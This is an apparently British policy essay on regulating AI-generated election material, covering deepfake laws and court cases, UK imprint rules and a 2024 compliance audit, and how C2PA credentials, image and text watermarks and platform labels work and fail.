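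California's companion law on platforms, AB 2655, exempts minor changes that do not significantly alter what the content appears to show or mean. Imprint law already has a similar idea in its sharing rule, where changing the meaning is one way an alteration becomes material.

The deceptive-content trigger looks like the best fit because it targets the harm, but it is the hardest to apply because campaigners have to predict what a reasonable person would believe and whether a candidate would be harmed as a result. It also leaves out fakes that flatter a candidate, such as the AI-made videos of the Glasgow Southside candidate greeting voters he never met.

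*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) gives real examples of content that is hard to classify under California's AB 2655. X Corp., which owns the social network X, is fighting the law in court, so it has an interest in making the law's definition of materially deceptive content look unworkable. In 2023 a user posted AI-made pictures of Donald Trump being forcibly arrested, which some viewers might have taken as news and others as comment. In 2024 a Harris campaign account posted a clip of JD Vance conceding that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. The clip ended just before he said "but not me and not Donald Trump", a cut that arguably reversed his point without changing his words or requiring AI. According to the brief, California's own lawyers would not tell the judge whether a parody video at the centre of the case was materially deceptive,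 and said only that people could argue it either way.

A labelling duty would probably work best if it applied to AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that a reasonable person could mistake for a genuine recording of real people, places or events. The EU's legal definition of a deepfake is already this wide. The duty would cover the examples of the clinic, the cloned voice and the confession, but not the cartoon. Campaigners would have to judge how realistic the material seemed, but not whom it might hurt. A labelling rule can reasonably be wider than a ban, because a campaigner who labels something unnecessarily has only added a few words to the screen.

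### Why text is the hardest case

None of this deals with text. California's definition covers only audio and visual media, so it excludes both a leaflet drafted entirely by a chatbot and a typed confession under the opponent's name.

A picture, unlike text, can pass for evidence that something happened in front of a camera. Voters know that politicians use speechwriters, and if a chatbot replaces the speechwriter, the promoter remains responsible for the words. It is also hard to say when text becomes AI-generated. A writer might draft a paragraph, ask a chatbot to shorten it, restore two of the original sentences and accept a suggested headline. Any threshold for the percentage of machine-written words would be arbitrary, and nobody could calculate that percentage afterwards.

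An investigator could not settle the matter with detection software either. Gueorguieva and colleagues used a commercial detector on American campaign text and treated its results as estimates, because such tools wrongly flag some human writing as AI-generated and their accuracy varies with length and genre. They had to discard passages shorter than the detector's minimum of 70 tokens (words or parts of words). Many slogans, headlines and social media posts are shorter than that.

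The EU's solution fits campaign material well. It requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A leaflet that John had checked and published under his own name would very likely be exempt, with the imprint taking the place of an AI label.

The more worrying use of AI text is to invent supporters. A campaign could have a chatbot write two hundred differently worded posts and publish them from accounts that appear to belong to local residents. These posts would mislead readers about who is speaking, so a "made with AI" label would be a poor remedy even if the campaign complied. If the posts are election material and a party is behind them, imprint law already requires the party's name on every one.

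### Leaflets, satire and the American courts

American judges have long been suspicious of duties to sign political material. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to name who wrote or printed it and who had it distributed. The ordinance was close to the British rule of naming the printer and publisher. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets urging a boycott of shops whose suppliers refused to employ people of all races equally. A court fined him ten dollars because the leaflets lacked the required names.

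The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. The city said it wanted to identify people responsible for fraud and libel, but its rule covered every handbill, harmless or not. Justice Black's opinion treated the British history of naming printers as a warning, recalling the English press licensing laws and the punishment of people who distributed forbidden books.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned election material. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaving her name and address off some of her leaflets opposing a local school tax, which were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The US Supreme Court ruled for her by seven votes to two, reasoning that a private citizen's name did little to help readers judge the merits of her argument and that Ohio had more direct ways to punish false statements. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that almost every state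 had a similar law and that people are less careful with the truth when they can't be held to account.

American politics still has disclosure rules after these decisions, but courts protect lone leafleters from them much more strongly than they protect large advertisers. In *Citizens United* (2010), the case best known for freeing corporate election spending, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to state in certain broadcast adverts who was responsible for them.

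A lawsuit over California's deepfake laws tested how judges would treat AI-generated political content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock advert in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. In September he signed AB 2839, which covers people who distribute deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued the same day.

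Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, and on 29 August 2025 he blocked it permanently for the people who had sued. He applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that it has a compelling reason to restrict speech and has chosen the least restrictive way of doing so. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling reason to act, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to do it.

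The law discriminated by viewpoint because it penalised fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also let anyone who received the content sue, including for damages, which Mendez thought invited malicious lawsuits. The printers of 1811 had made a similar complaint about common informers. Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about when and how to vote, and said the state had not shown that fact-checking was inadequate.

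AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a notice saying it had been manipulated. California compared the notice to campaign finance disclosures, which courts review more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists do creative work, and held that strict scrutiny applied. The notice had to be so large that it would often fill the screen, and he concluded that it "would kill the joke". Smaller text would answer the complaint about size, but not the deeper objection that the state was dictating part of the satirist's message.

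Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on different grounds, holding on 5 August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He reasoned that adding a label is similar to editing a post. California appealed, and the parties filed their main briefs between January and March 2026, but there appears to have been no decision by early December. Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, so a ruling on Section 230 alone would have little bearing on a duty on campaigners.

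Minnesota's law making election deepfakes a crime has so far survived for procedural reasons, in two decisions that don't settle whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law because one challenger had waited too long and the other had no standing to sue (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). A district judge had already denied X Corp.'s request for a ruling in its own challenge, also for lack of standing (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

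### Why Britain can require more

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law, serve a listed legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". In practice, judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate. A government does not have to prove that it chose the least restrictive option.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights still protects political speech. In *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated it by capping an independent campaigner's spending on leaflets about candidates at £5. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the same court upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, but only by nine votes to eight. Requiring a name or a short notice on material that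 people remain free to publish is much milder than the spending cap or the ban.

British courts also have less power over legislation. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge can declare an Act of the UK Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Judges can overturn an Act of the Scottish Parliament on the same ground, so Scotland's wider imprint rule is more exposed to challenge.

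Imprints help Britain enforce its limits on campaign spending. The US Supreme Court has rejected most such limits since 1976, so an American state cannot give that reason for requiring leafleters to identify themselves.

These duties can do harm even though British law permits them. The Court in *McIntyre* noted that an author may fear retaliation from an employer or an official, fear being shunned, or simply want privacy. A nurse in Airdrie who prints a leaflet blaming a sitting politician for conditions on her ward has to put her name on it. She can use a PO box to keep her home address private, but her manager will still know who wrote it. If she posts the same words online without paying, she can stay anonymous. Parliament has given private citizens online much of the protection that *McIntyre* gave them on paper, and it is hard to see why the nurse should have less of it when she prints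 a leaflet.

An AI label need not reveal who made the material, since "made with AI" identifies nobody. But if the law required everyone to use a single marker containing both the imprint and the AI notice, private citizens would have to disclose their names.

Satire needs separate treatment. British imprint law mostly does not cover comedians because of its purpose tests and its list of speakers. An AI rule with the same scope would not cover Kohls if he posted his video unpaid and on his own behalf. It would cover a party that posted the same video, and the party would have a weaker claim to creative freedom. The EU requires evidently satirical deepfakes to carry a disclosure that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a line in the closing credits might be enough, whereas California sought to require a notice across the screen.

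If the labelling duty covered only paid adverts and listed campaigners, it would miss the anonymous individual who posts a fake recording of a candidate's confession. This is a serious gap, but extending the duty to everyone would do little to close it. A forger who wants voters to believe the confession will not label it, while thousands of people would be legally required to label jokes they make for their friends. Parliament could exempt private citizens from the labelling rule and deal with the forger more directly, by making it an offence to publish a fake recording of a candidate with intent to deceive voters.

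## Placing an imprint where voters can see it

Campaigners who need an imprint must also put it somewhere voters can see it. For print, the law specifies which page the imprint goes on but not the size of the type. Online, the imprint must be legible and on the material itself, but it can be a click away if the platform leaves no room for it. Researchers who checked campaign material from the 2024 general election found that about half of the digital imprints were a click away, and that nearly a third of the items that needed an imprint had none.

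### On paper

Section 110 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* requires a document printed wholly or mainly on one side, such as a poster, to carry the imprint on that side. A longer document must carry it on the first or last page. A newspaper advert must itself contain the promoter's and principal's details, while the name of the newspaper's printer goes on the paper's first or last page.

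A window poster with its imprint on the back breaks the law. But a leaflet can comply with an imprint at the foot of the last page in type that few people could read, because section 110 has no minimum type size or legibility requirement.

Australia has a stricter standard. Its equivalent of the imprint must be "reasonably prominent", contrast with its background and be legible from the distance at which people are meant to read the material. In *Australian Electoral Commission v Kelly* (2023), the Federal Court of Australia considered posters for an MP, Craig Kelly, that were up to 1.2 metres wide but carried these details in 8-point type, smaller than the print in most books. His designer believed that 8-point was the legal minimum. When the regulator objected, Kelly asked what size it would accept, and ordered stickers in 20-point type to cover the old wording. The regulator still took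 him to court, and lost. A minimum letter height would be easier for designers to follow, and for anyone to check, than a phrase like "reasonably prominent".

### Online

Section 41 of the *Elections Act 2022* and the Electoral Commission's guidance together amount to a procedure:

1. Put the imprint in the post, advert or web page itself, as text. Only material that consists solely of sound can have a spoken imprint, so a video needs a written one even if the narrator reads out the names.
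2. If that is not "reasonably practicable", put the imprint somewhere directly accessible from the material, usually one click away.
3. Make sure people can read it on any device, and that it stays on screen long enough.
4. Make sure it survives sharing. If someone reposts the material unaltered, the imprint or the route to it must still be there.
5. If the platform allows neither location, do not publish the material there.

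Whether the first location is reasonably practicable depends on what the platform can technically do. Campaigners cannot move the imprint on the grounds that it spoils the design, makes the message less effective or takes time to add. This makes sense because almost every campaigner would prefer a cleaner picture, so an exception for taste would apply to nearly everything. An investigator can also look up a platform's character limit, but has no good way to test whether a designer sincerely thought the imprint spoiled the design.

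The UK government's example of a justified fallback is a text-only tweet with a character limit. The specimen imprint for Jane Doe and her agent, with their shared address, is 90 characters long, about a third of an ordinary 280-character post on X, formerly Twitter. If the post includes a picture or video, the fallback is usually not justified, because the imprint can go in the picture. On TikTok, the fallback is the harder option. When the Commission wrote its guidance, a TikTok profile had room for only 80 characters, too few for the specimen, and the Commission advised campaigners to put the imprint in the video.

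An imprint in the short biography at the top of a profile counts as "directly accessible", because clicking the account's name leads straight to it, but one on a separate "About" page usually does not unless the post links to it. A campaigner who uses the biography must keep the imprint there for as long as the post is up and still needs one.

These details matter because following the guidance is a statutory defence, as the Electoral Commission's slide presentation *Digital Imprints* (2023) notes. A campaigner whose case matches one of the published examples is therefore fairly safe.

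An imprint must be legible on any device, and one that is easy to read on a monitor may be too small on a phone. Suppose Jane Smith's designer makes a square graphic 1,080 pixels wide, with the imprint in letters 15 pixels high. The letters are nearly 3 millimetres tall on a monitor that displays the graphic 20 centimetres wide, and about 1 millimetre tall on a phone screen 7 centimetres wide. The designer may approve the proof on the monitor, but many voters will see the graphic on a phone. The guidance does not set a letter height or a minimum time on screen.

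### The audit of the 2024 election

The general election of July 2024 was the first under the UK-wide digital rules. Dommett, Luke and Gordon (2025), in *Making elections more transparent?*, checked how 298 campaigners had applied them: 22 national parties (counting some Scottish and Welsh branches separately), 84 local parties, 134 candidates and 58 registered non-party campaigners. They looked at adverts on Facebook and posts on Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram.

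For each campaigner and format, the researchers took the first item posted on 3 July, the day before polling, or, if there was none, the latest campaign item from earlier in 2024. That could have produced 1,490 items, but many campaigners did not use every format, and the researchers found 1,140. They judged that 991 of these needed an imprint.

Three coders recorded whether each item had an imprint, where it was, how many clicks it took to reach, whether it was legible and how long it stayed on screen. Two people independently coded a tenth of the items, and their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually treat scores above 0.8 as reliable.

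Of every 1,000 items that needed an imprint, about:

- 311 had no imprint at all;
- 344 had an imprint that failed at least one of the researchers' tests;
- 289 had an imprint one click away that passed the tests for that location;
- 56 had an imprint in the material itself that passed every test.

The Electoral Reform Society gave the last figure, 5.7% before rounding, in its briefing on the current Bill. On its own, the figure understates compliance, because an imprint one click away is lawful when the platform leaves no room for it. Dommett and her colleagues did not assess how many campaigns this applied to, so on their reading of the guidance, the share that complied was somewhere between 5.7% and about 35%.

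That reading was strict in places. The researchers failed any imprint inside a video that the viewer had to click to start, although the guidance does not clearly forbid putting one there. They also chose the five-second minimum themselves. The paper reports whether imprints were "legible", but the coders judged whether each one was easy to spot. Small grey type might fail that test even if someone looking for it could read it.

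The table gives the results by format and by type of campaigner. The columns on location, legibility and time cover all 722 items with an imprint, including 39 that did not need one.

| | Items needing an imprint | Had one | Imprint in the material itself | Judged legible | On screen under 5 seconds | In the material and passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook adverts | 172 | 85% | 70% | 45% | 19% | 15 items |
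| Facebook posts | 245 | 69% | 38% | 63% | 10% | 7 items |
| X posts | 217 | 73% | 29% | 70% | 10% | 11 items |
| TikTok posts | 147 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 40% | 10 items |
| Instagram posts | 210 | 57% | 50% | 66% | 16% | 13 items |
| National parties | 90 | 93% | 41% | 50% | 9% | 5 items |
| Local parties | 264 | 63% | 51% | 58% | 16% | 13 items |
| Candidates | 551 | 69% | 48% | 63% | 20% | 24 items |
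| Non-party campaigners | 86 | 64% | 48% | 76% | 9% | 14 items |
| All | 991 | 69% | 48% | 62% | 17% | 56 items |

### Missing, misplaced and unreadable imprints

National parties rarely omitted the imprint, but half of the imprints they included were hard to read. These parties presumably have staff who know the law, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the tiny type. Non-party campaigners omitted the imprint far more often, but those they included were usually legible. Training might help a local party that has never heard of digital imprints, but a national party that prints its imprint in pale grey needs a clearer minimum standard, or a real risk of punishment for breaking the existing one.

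Coders recorded 395 reasons why imprints were illegible. The most common was small type, with 222, followed by poor contrast with the background, with 82. In 15 cases something else in the picture or post partly or wholly covered the imprint, and in two the text ran vertically. On TikTok, 40% of imprints were on screen for less than five seconds, often because campaigners showed them for only part of the video.

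It is harder to judge whether an imprint was misplaced. Campaigners put 376 of the 722 imprints outside the material, and nearly all of these were one click away, as the guidance allows when it isn't practical to include the imprint in the material itself. The researchers saw many cases where the imprint could have gone in the post, but they did not count them, so the audit does not show how many of the 376 met that condition.

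### The limits of a manual sample

The researchers picked accounts by hand, so their percentages describe the sample, not all campaign material. The sample gives small parties far more weight than they have in the country. Of the 14 parties whose local branches they examined, six were Northern Irish, although Northern Ireland elects only 18 of the UK's 650 MPs. Northern Irish parties accounted for 47 of the 99 local-party items with no imprint, which is close to their share of the parties examined.

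One item per format is also weak evidence of a campaigner's usual practice, and the audit gave a post seen by fifty people the same weight as one seen by a million. The coders worked only on desktop computers, so they could not test legibility on a phone. They did not look for anonymous or short-lived accounts. Dommett and colleagues think campaigners who use such accounts may comply even less, which is plausible, since well-known parties have reputations to protect.

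### Did the fallback become normal?

Slightly more than half of the imprints in this sample were in the fallback location rather than the intended one. Campaigners may have taken the easier option because the law allowed it, or the platforms may have given them little choice.

Facebook posts are the best evidence that campaigners used the fallback even when they did not have to. Facebook allows posts of many thousands of characters, so a 90-character imprint nearly always fits, yet 62% of the imprints for Facebook posts were outside the post. All five formats had some items with a fully compliant imprint in the material, so no platform made this impossible.

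Platform design still made a large difference. Facebook adverts and posts appear in the same feed, yet 70% of imprints for adverts were in the material, compared with 38% for posts. Facebook gives advertisers a disclaimer line at the top of the advert, where the imprint can go. Someone writing an ordinary post can either remember to type the imprint into every post or put it in their profile once. On X, where the character limit constrains text-only posts, 71% of imprints were outside the post. Campaigners seem to have put the imprint wherever each platform made it easiest, whether or not that was the legally preferred location.

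The audit cannot show what campaigners would have done without a fallback. Some would have moved the imprint into the post, but others might have left it out. Imprints in the material also passed the audit's tests less often. Only 56 of 346 passed, compared with about 286 of the 376 fallback imprints. The tests differed by location, but the published totals imply that at least 182 of the 346 imprints in the material were hard to read. Text in a profile appears in the platform's standard type and stays there, whereas a designer can shrink the text in a picture or cut it from a video after two seconds. A rule that requires the imprint in the material but sets no minimum size may therefore only replace readable imprints one click away with unreadable ones in the post itself.

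### Where an AI label should go

The case for a fallback is much weaker for an AI label. "Made with AI" is 12 characters long, so a character limit is hardly ever a good excuse. If the duty covers only realistic images, audio and video, the label can always go in the picture or soundtrack.

A profile is also the wrong place for an AI label. Jane Smith's name and address apply to everything she posts, so one imprint can cover all of it. But if she posts a real photograph of the clinic on Monday and an AI-made one on Tuesday, voters cannot tell which is which from a line in her profile saying that some of her pictures use AI. And if someone saves the Tuesday picture and sends it to a WhatsApp group, the profile does not go with it.

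An AI labelling rule should therefore require the label to appear in the image or video itself, or to be spoken in an audio recording, with no option to put it elsewhere. It should also set a minimum size as a share of the picture, so that the label scales with the screen. If the height of the letters were 3% of the picture's width, they would be about 2 millimetres high on a phone screen 7 centimetres wide, roughly the height of capitals in newspaper print. That is far smaller than the notice California required of satirists. In a video, the label should stay on screen for as long as the AI-made footage does, since a viewer may arrive late or leave early.

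Parliament could set the same minimum size for imprints, although the current Bill does not. The UK Government's summary of its imprint measures includes no change to placement or legibility. The Bill would let the Commission make small corrections to its guidance, such as updating a platform's name, without ministers' approval, but a new minimum letter height is unlikely to count as a small correction.

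## Attaching a provenance mark to AI images, video and text

A visible label no longer helps once someone removes it, and a platform that handles millions of uploads needs something its software can read. AI providers therefore add machine-readable marks, usually a content credential attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content. Plain text can carry only a watermark, which is often unreliable.

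### How a content credential works

Suppose John Smith, Jane's agent, asks an image generator for "a derelict health centre with weeds". If the generator follows the C2PA standard, the picture comes with a credential. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide based on version 2.4 of the standard, describes what goes into it. In simplified form, the generator's software does four things:

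1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. For a new AI image, these include a "created" entry with the time, the name of the generator and a standard code meaning that a trained AI model made the whole picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Changing even one pixel would produce a different string, so the hash ties the statements to this particular picture.
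3. It gathers references to the statements and the hash into a "claim", and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It stores the result inside the file, or separately, for example online.

The provider can also include the model's name, the user's prompt, and a record of which regions of a picture AI changed. John's prompt would be strong evidence that his picture of the boarded-up clinic isn't a photograph. But prompts can be private, and OpenAI leaves them out of its marks.

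If John then darkens the sky in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new record that starts with an "opened" entry, points back to the generator's record and lists his change as a human edit. If he uses AI to paint a cracked sign over the door, the program records that change with an AI code. A reader can follow the records back to the generator as long as every program along the way took part.

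Software that displays the credential recalculates the hash to see whether anyone has changed the picture since the last signature. It also checks the signature with the public key that matches the secret one, to see whether anyone has altered the record. Finally, it traces the signer's certificate, which links the key to an organisation, back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA uses the same kind of certificate that secures websites.

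A record can pass all these checks and still be incomplete. If someone adds a picture without a credential to a design, the editing program may record that AI made the picture, but only if it has that information. Readers then have to trust the signer that the record is accurate. Security researchers have also found that the current specification does not meet some of its own security goals. A valid credential is good evidence of where a file came from, but a court should not treat it as conclusive.

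### Whose identity the signature proves

The clinic picture carries the signature of the company that runs the generator. John's edit adds a second signature, from the maker of the editing program. Neither signature identifies John or Jane. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional addition that lets people or organisations state their role in making the file and prove that they control a digital identity. A party could use it to sign its campaign pictures.

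Adding people's names by default would be risky. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs production software that supports C2PA and enters the name, email address and country it asks for. If she later sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, the file may identify her even though she never used AI. The nurse in Airdrie, who can lawfully post online without an imprint, could lose her anonymity in the same way.

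WITNESS (2026) proposed to the drafters of the EU's code of practice that information about tools, models and edits be compulsory, while data that could be traced to a person be protected by default. This is a sensible rule that UK drafters could also adopt, since the imprint already names the people voters are entitled to identify.

### How a watermark hides in a picture

A watermark changes the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which one program, the encoder, adds the mark to a finished picture and another, the decoder, looks for it. Because the picture is already finished, a company can use the encoder with any image generator. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

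A much cruder scheme than SynthID shows how software can find a signal that nobody can see. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, a secret key divides the pixels at random into two equal groups. The encoder raises the brightness of every pixel in one group by 1 and lowers it by 1 in the other.

The decoder, which has the key, compares the average brightness of the two groups. The averages differ by about 2 in the marked picture, compared with about 0.1 by chance in a typical unmarked one. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, chance differences double to about 0.2, but the difference from the mark is still about ten times larger. The decoder must then work out which part of the picture it has, which is one reason real systems are more complicated.

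The same principle works for sound, where the encoder makes changes too small to hear, and for video, where it can mark the frames. Longer clips give the decoder more data. OpenAI finds that audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results, so a three-second clip of a candidate's cloned voice may be too short.

A decoder produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the tool reports a watermark. Lowering this threshold catches more marked images but also produces more false alarms. *SynthID-Image* treats setting the threshold, and deciding when the tool should decline to give an answer, as part of deploying the system.

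OpenAI says a positive result means that one of its tools probably processed the content, but doesn't show how much of it the tool made. If the Scottish National Party had used such a tool to sharpen the billboard behind John Swinney, the real photograph could have carried the same watermark as the invented clinic. An investigator could use the watermark to show that a campaigner had used AI, but would still have to judge whether the use was serious enough to need a label.

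### How a watermark hides in text

When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a leaflet, no file comes with it to hold a credential. A text watermark is instead a pattern in the choice of words. This is possible because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are often several good candidates for the next one.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed an influential way to use those choices. Before the model generates each token, a secret rule uses the preceding text to mark part of the vocabulary as "favoured". The model is then more likely to pick a favoured token when several tokens would fit. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a detector that has the rule can count the favoured tokens.

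Suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured at each step. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should then contain about 50 favoured ones. The detector calculates how far the actual count is from that expectation, measured in standard deviations. For *n* tokens, of which *f* are favoured, the score is:

z = (*f* − 0.25*n*) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × *n*)

If the watermark raises the favoured share to 45%, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about 90 favoured tokens. Without the watermark, the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so the score is (90 − 50) ÷ 6.1, or about 6.5. The table shows how shortening or rewriting the passage affects the score, assuming that the rewritten parts contain favoured tokens only by chance.

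| Passage | Tokens | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens found | Score | Unmarked passages that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet text, unchanged | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million |
| Leaflet text, half rewritten | 200 | 50 | 70 | 3.3 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Leaflet text, three-quarters rewritten | 200 | 50 | 60 | 1.6 | About 1 in 16 |
| Slogan, unchanged | 20 | 5 | 9 | 2.1 | About 1 in 25 |

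The slogan has the same proportion of favoured tokens as the unchanged leaflet, but it has too few tokens to rule out chance. Even the half-rewritten leaflet's score would be too low a threshold for a platform that checked a million posts, because it would wrongly flag about 1,000 unmarked ones. A stronger watermark would help, and the 2023 paper reported detection from as few as 25 tokens, but pushing the model too hard towards favoured tokens can make the writing worse.

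AI companies now use subtler watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Claude, the company's language model, normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark on, a secret key and the preceding words supply the randomness. No word becomes more likely overall, but the sequence of choices matches the key more closely than would be expected by chance.

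Text with only one right answer leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, whose second word has to be "Mathematica". In campaign material, the same applies to a polling date, a councillor's voting record or the imprint. If John writes a leaflet and asks Claude to correct only the punctuation, there may be too few changes for a watermark to be detected. But if he asks Claude to translate the leaflet into Polish, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though the argument is John's.

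In practice, detection falls well short of the result in the table's first row. OpenAI tested its text watermark, textGrain, with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It detected 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages where the detection rate was below 60%, and detection improved.

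AI-written text in a British leaflet may carry no watermark. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, although business customers can turn the watermark on anywhere through its API. Anthropic has no lasting way to limit its watermark by region, so it watermarks text worldwide, starting with models launched since 2 August 2026. Voters cannot check for either watermark themselves because both companies restrict access to their detectors. OpenAI offers its text detector to research and academic institutions that apply.

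### From the generator to the doormat

The false clinic picture is an easier case than text because it can start with both marks. Suppose John makes it in ChatGPT, edits it and posts it on social media. He later asks a volunteer to put it on a leaflet. The volunteer can't find the original file, so they take a screenshot of the post.

| Step | Content credential | Watermark | Visible label in the picture |
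|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Present, signed by OpenAI | Present | Only if John adds one |
| Editing program | Continues if the program supports C2PA; otherwise lost, or no longer matches the picture | Usually survives light edits | Survives unless he crops or covers it |
| Platform upload | The platform may remove it, or read it without telling users | Often survives, but compression can weaken it | Survives |
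| Screenshot | Lost | May survive | Survives if it is in the frame |
| Printed leaflet | Lost | Uncertain, and a reader would have to photograph or scan the page to check | Survives |

OpenAI says it added the SynthID watermark because uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots can break or remove credentials. The watermark is designed to withstand light edits and screenshots, but heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable. OpenAI does not list printing among the changes it should survive.

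If the volunteer places her screenshot in a design program that supports C2PA, the program can sign a new, valid record for the leaflet file. That record may begin with the screenshot and contain nothing about the AI generator, even though nobody has tried to hide anything.

An ordinary reader of a printed leaflet can use only the label visible in the picture. Machine-readable marks are most useful online, where how well they work depends mostly on what happens to them when the file is uploaded.

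### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published the first audit of how platforms label AI content. Over three weeks it put 516 posts containing AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own generator but no other AI video, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

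A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

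These were easy cases because the content came from large companies that had promised to mark it, and the tester was not trying to deceive anyone. A campaign using an obscure generator would probably have fewer of its posts labelled. But the audits measured only what users could see, so an unlabelled post might still have contained a watermark. They also left out Facebook and X, where British campaigners post much of their content.

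In the 2024 imprint audit by Dommett and colleagues, campaigners had put an imprint on nearly 60% of the TikTok and Instagram posts that needed one. Both platforms' automated systems labelled a much smaller share of AI content. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but campaigners adding imprints by hand seem to have done better than the platforms' software.

Labelling failed both where content was generated and where it was posted. Meta did not seem to be attaching credentials to images from its own AI website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read credentials for internal purposes without showing users anything. Labelling worked when both the AI company and the platform used the credentials. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news-industry standards body IPTC,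 reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. This suggests the main obstacle is companies' unwillingness to use the technology.

TikTok has since joined C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Meta's record is a reason to wait for another audit before expecting much from TikTok's membership.

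If a platform shows no label, a fact-checker can upload the picture to the AI provider's own detector, if there is one. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of 13 companies with at least a million monthly users appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the tools they could find, and only one detector recognised all the images made by its own company's generator. Each tool looks mainly for its own company's marks, so someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try several.

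### The EU code of practice

The EU has tried to turn these techniques into a standard. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act to mark and label content. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show compliance, while others must justify their own methods. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

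For images, audio and video, the code normally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that currently meets the code's description of the metadata. Text that a user can copy freely needs only a watermark, and passages of up to 200 tokens (about 150 words in English) need no mark. This would exempt most slogans, social media posts and short leaflets.

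Providers must offer a free detector, though small providers may charge heavy users. All providers must give regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers unlimited free checks. For text watermarks, which are less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to expert users such as these. OpenAI's current terms for its text detector seem narrower, since they mention research and academic institutions but not newsrooms or fact-checkers.

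From 2 February 2027, providers' watermark detectors must also be interoperable. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, lists the options, including a shared detector and a readable "signpost" in the content that shows which company's detector to use. Either would save time for a British fact-checker investigating a viral video three days before polling.

Campaigners and others who publish deepfakes have separate commitments about visible labels. The label must normally be embedded in the content, and people must be able to recognise it at first sight, without clicking. The EU offers three optional icons. In user tests in several member states, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. These results are a good reason for a British rule to require words and not just a symbol.

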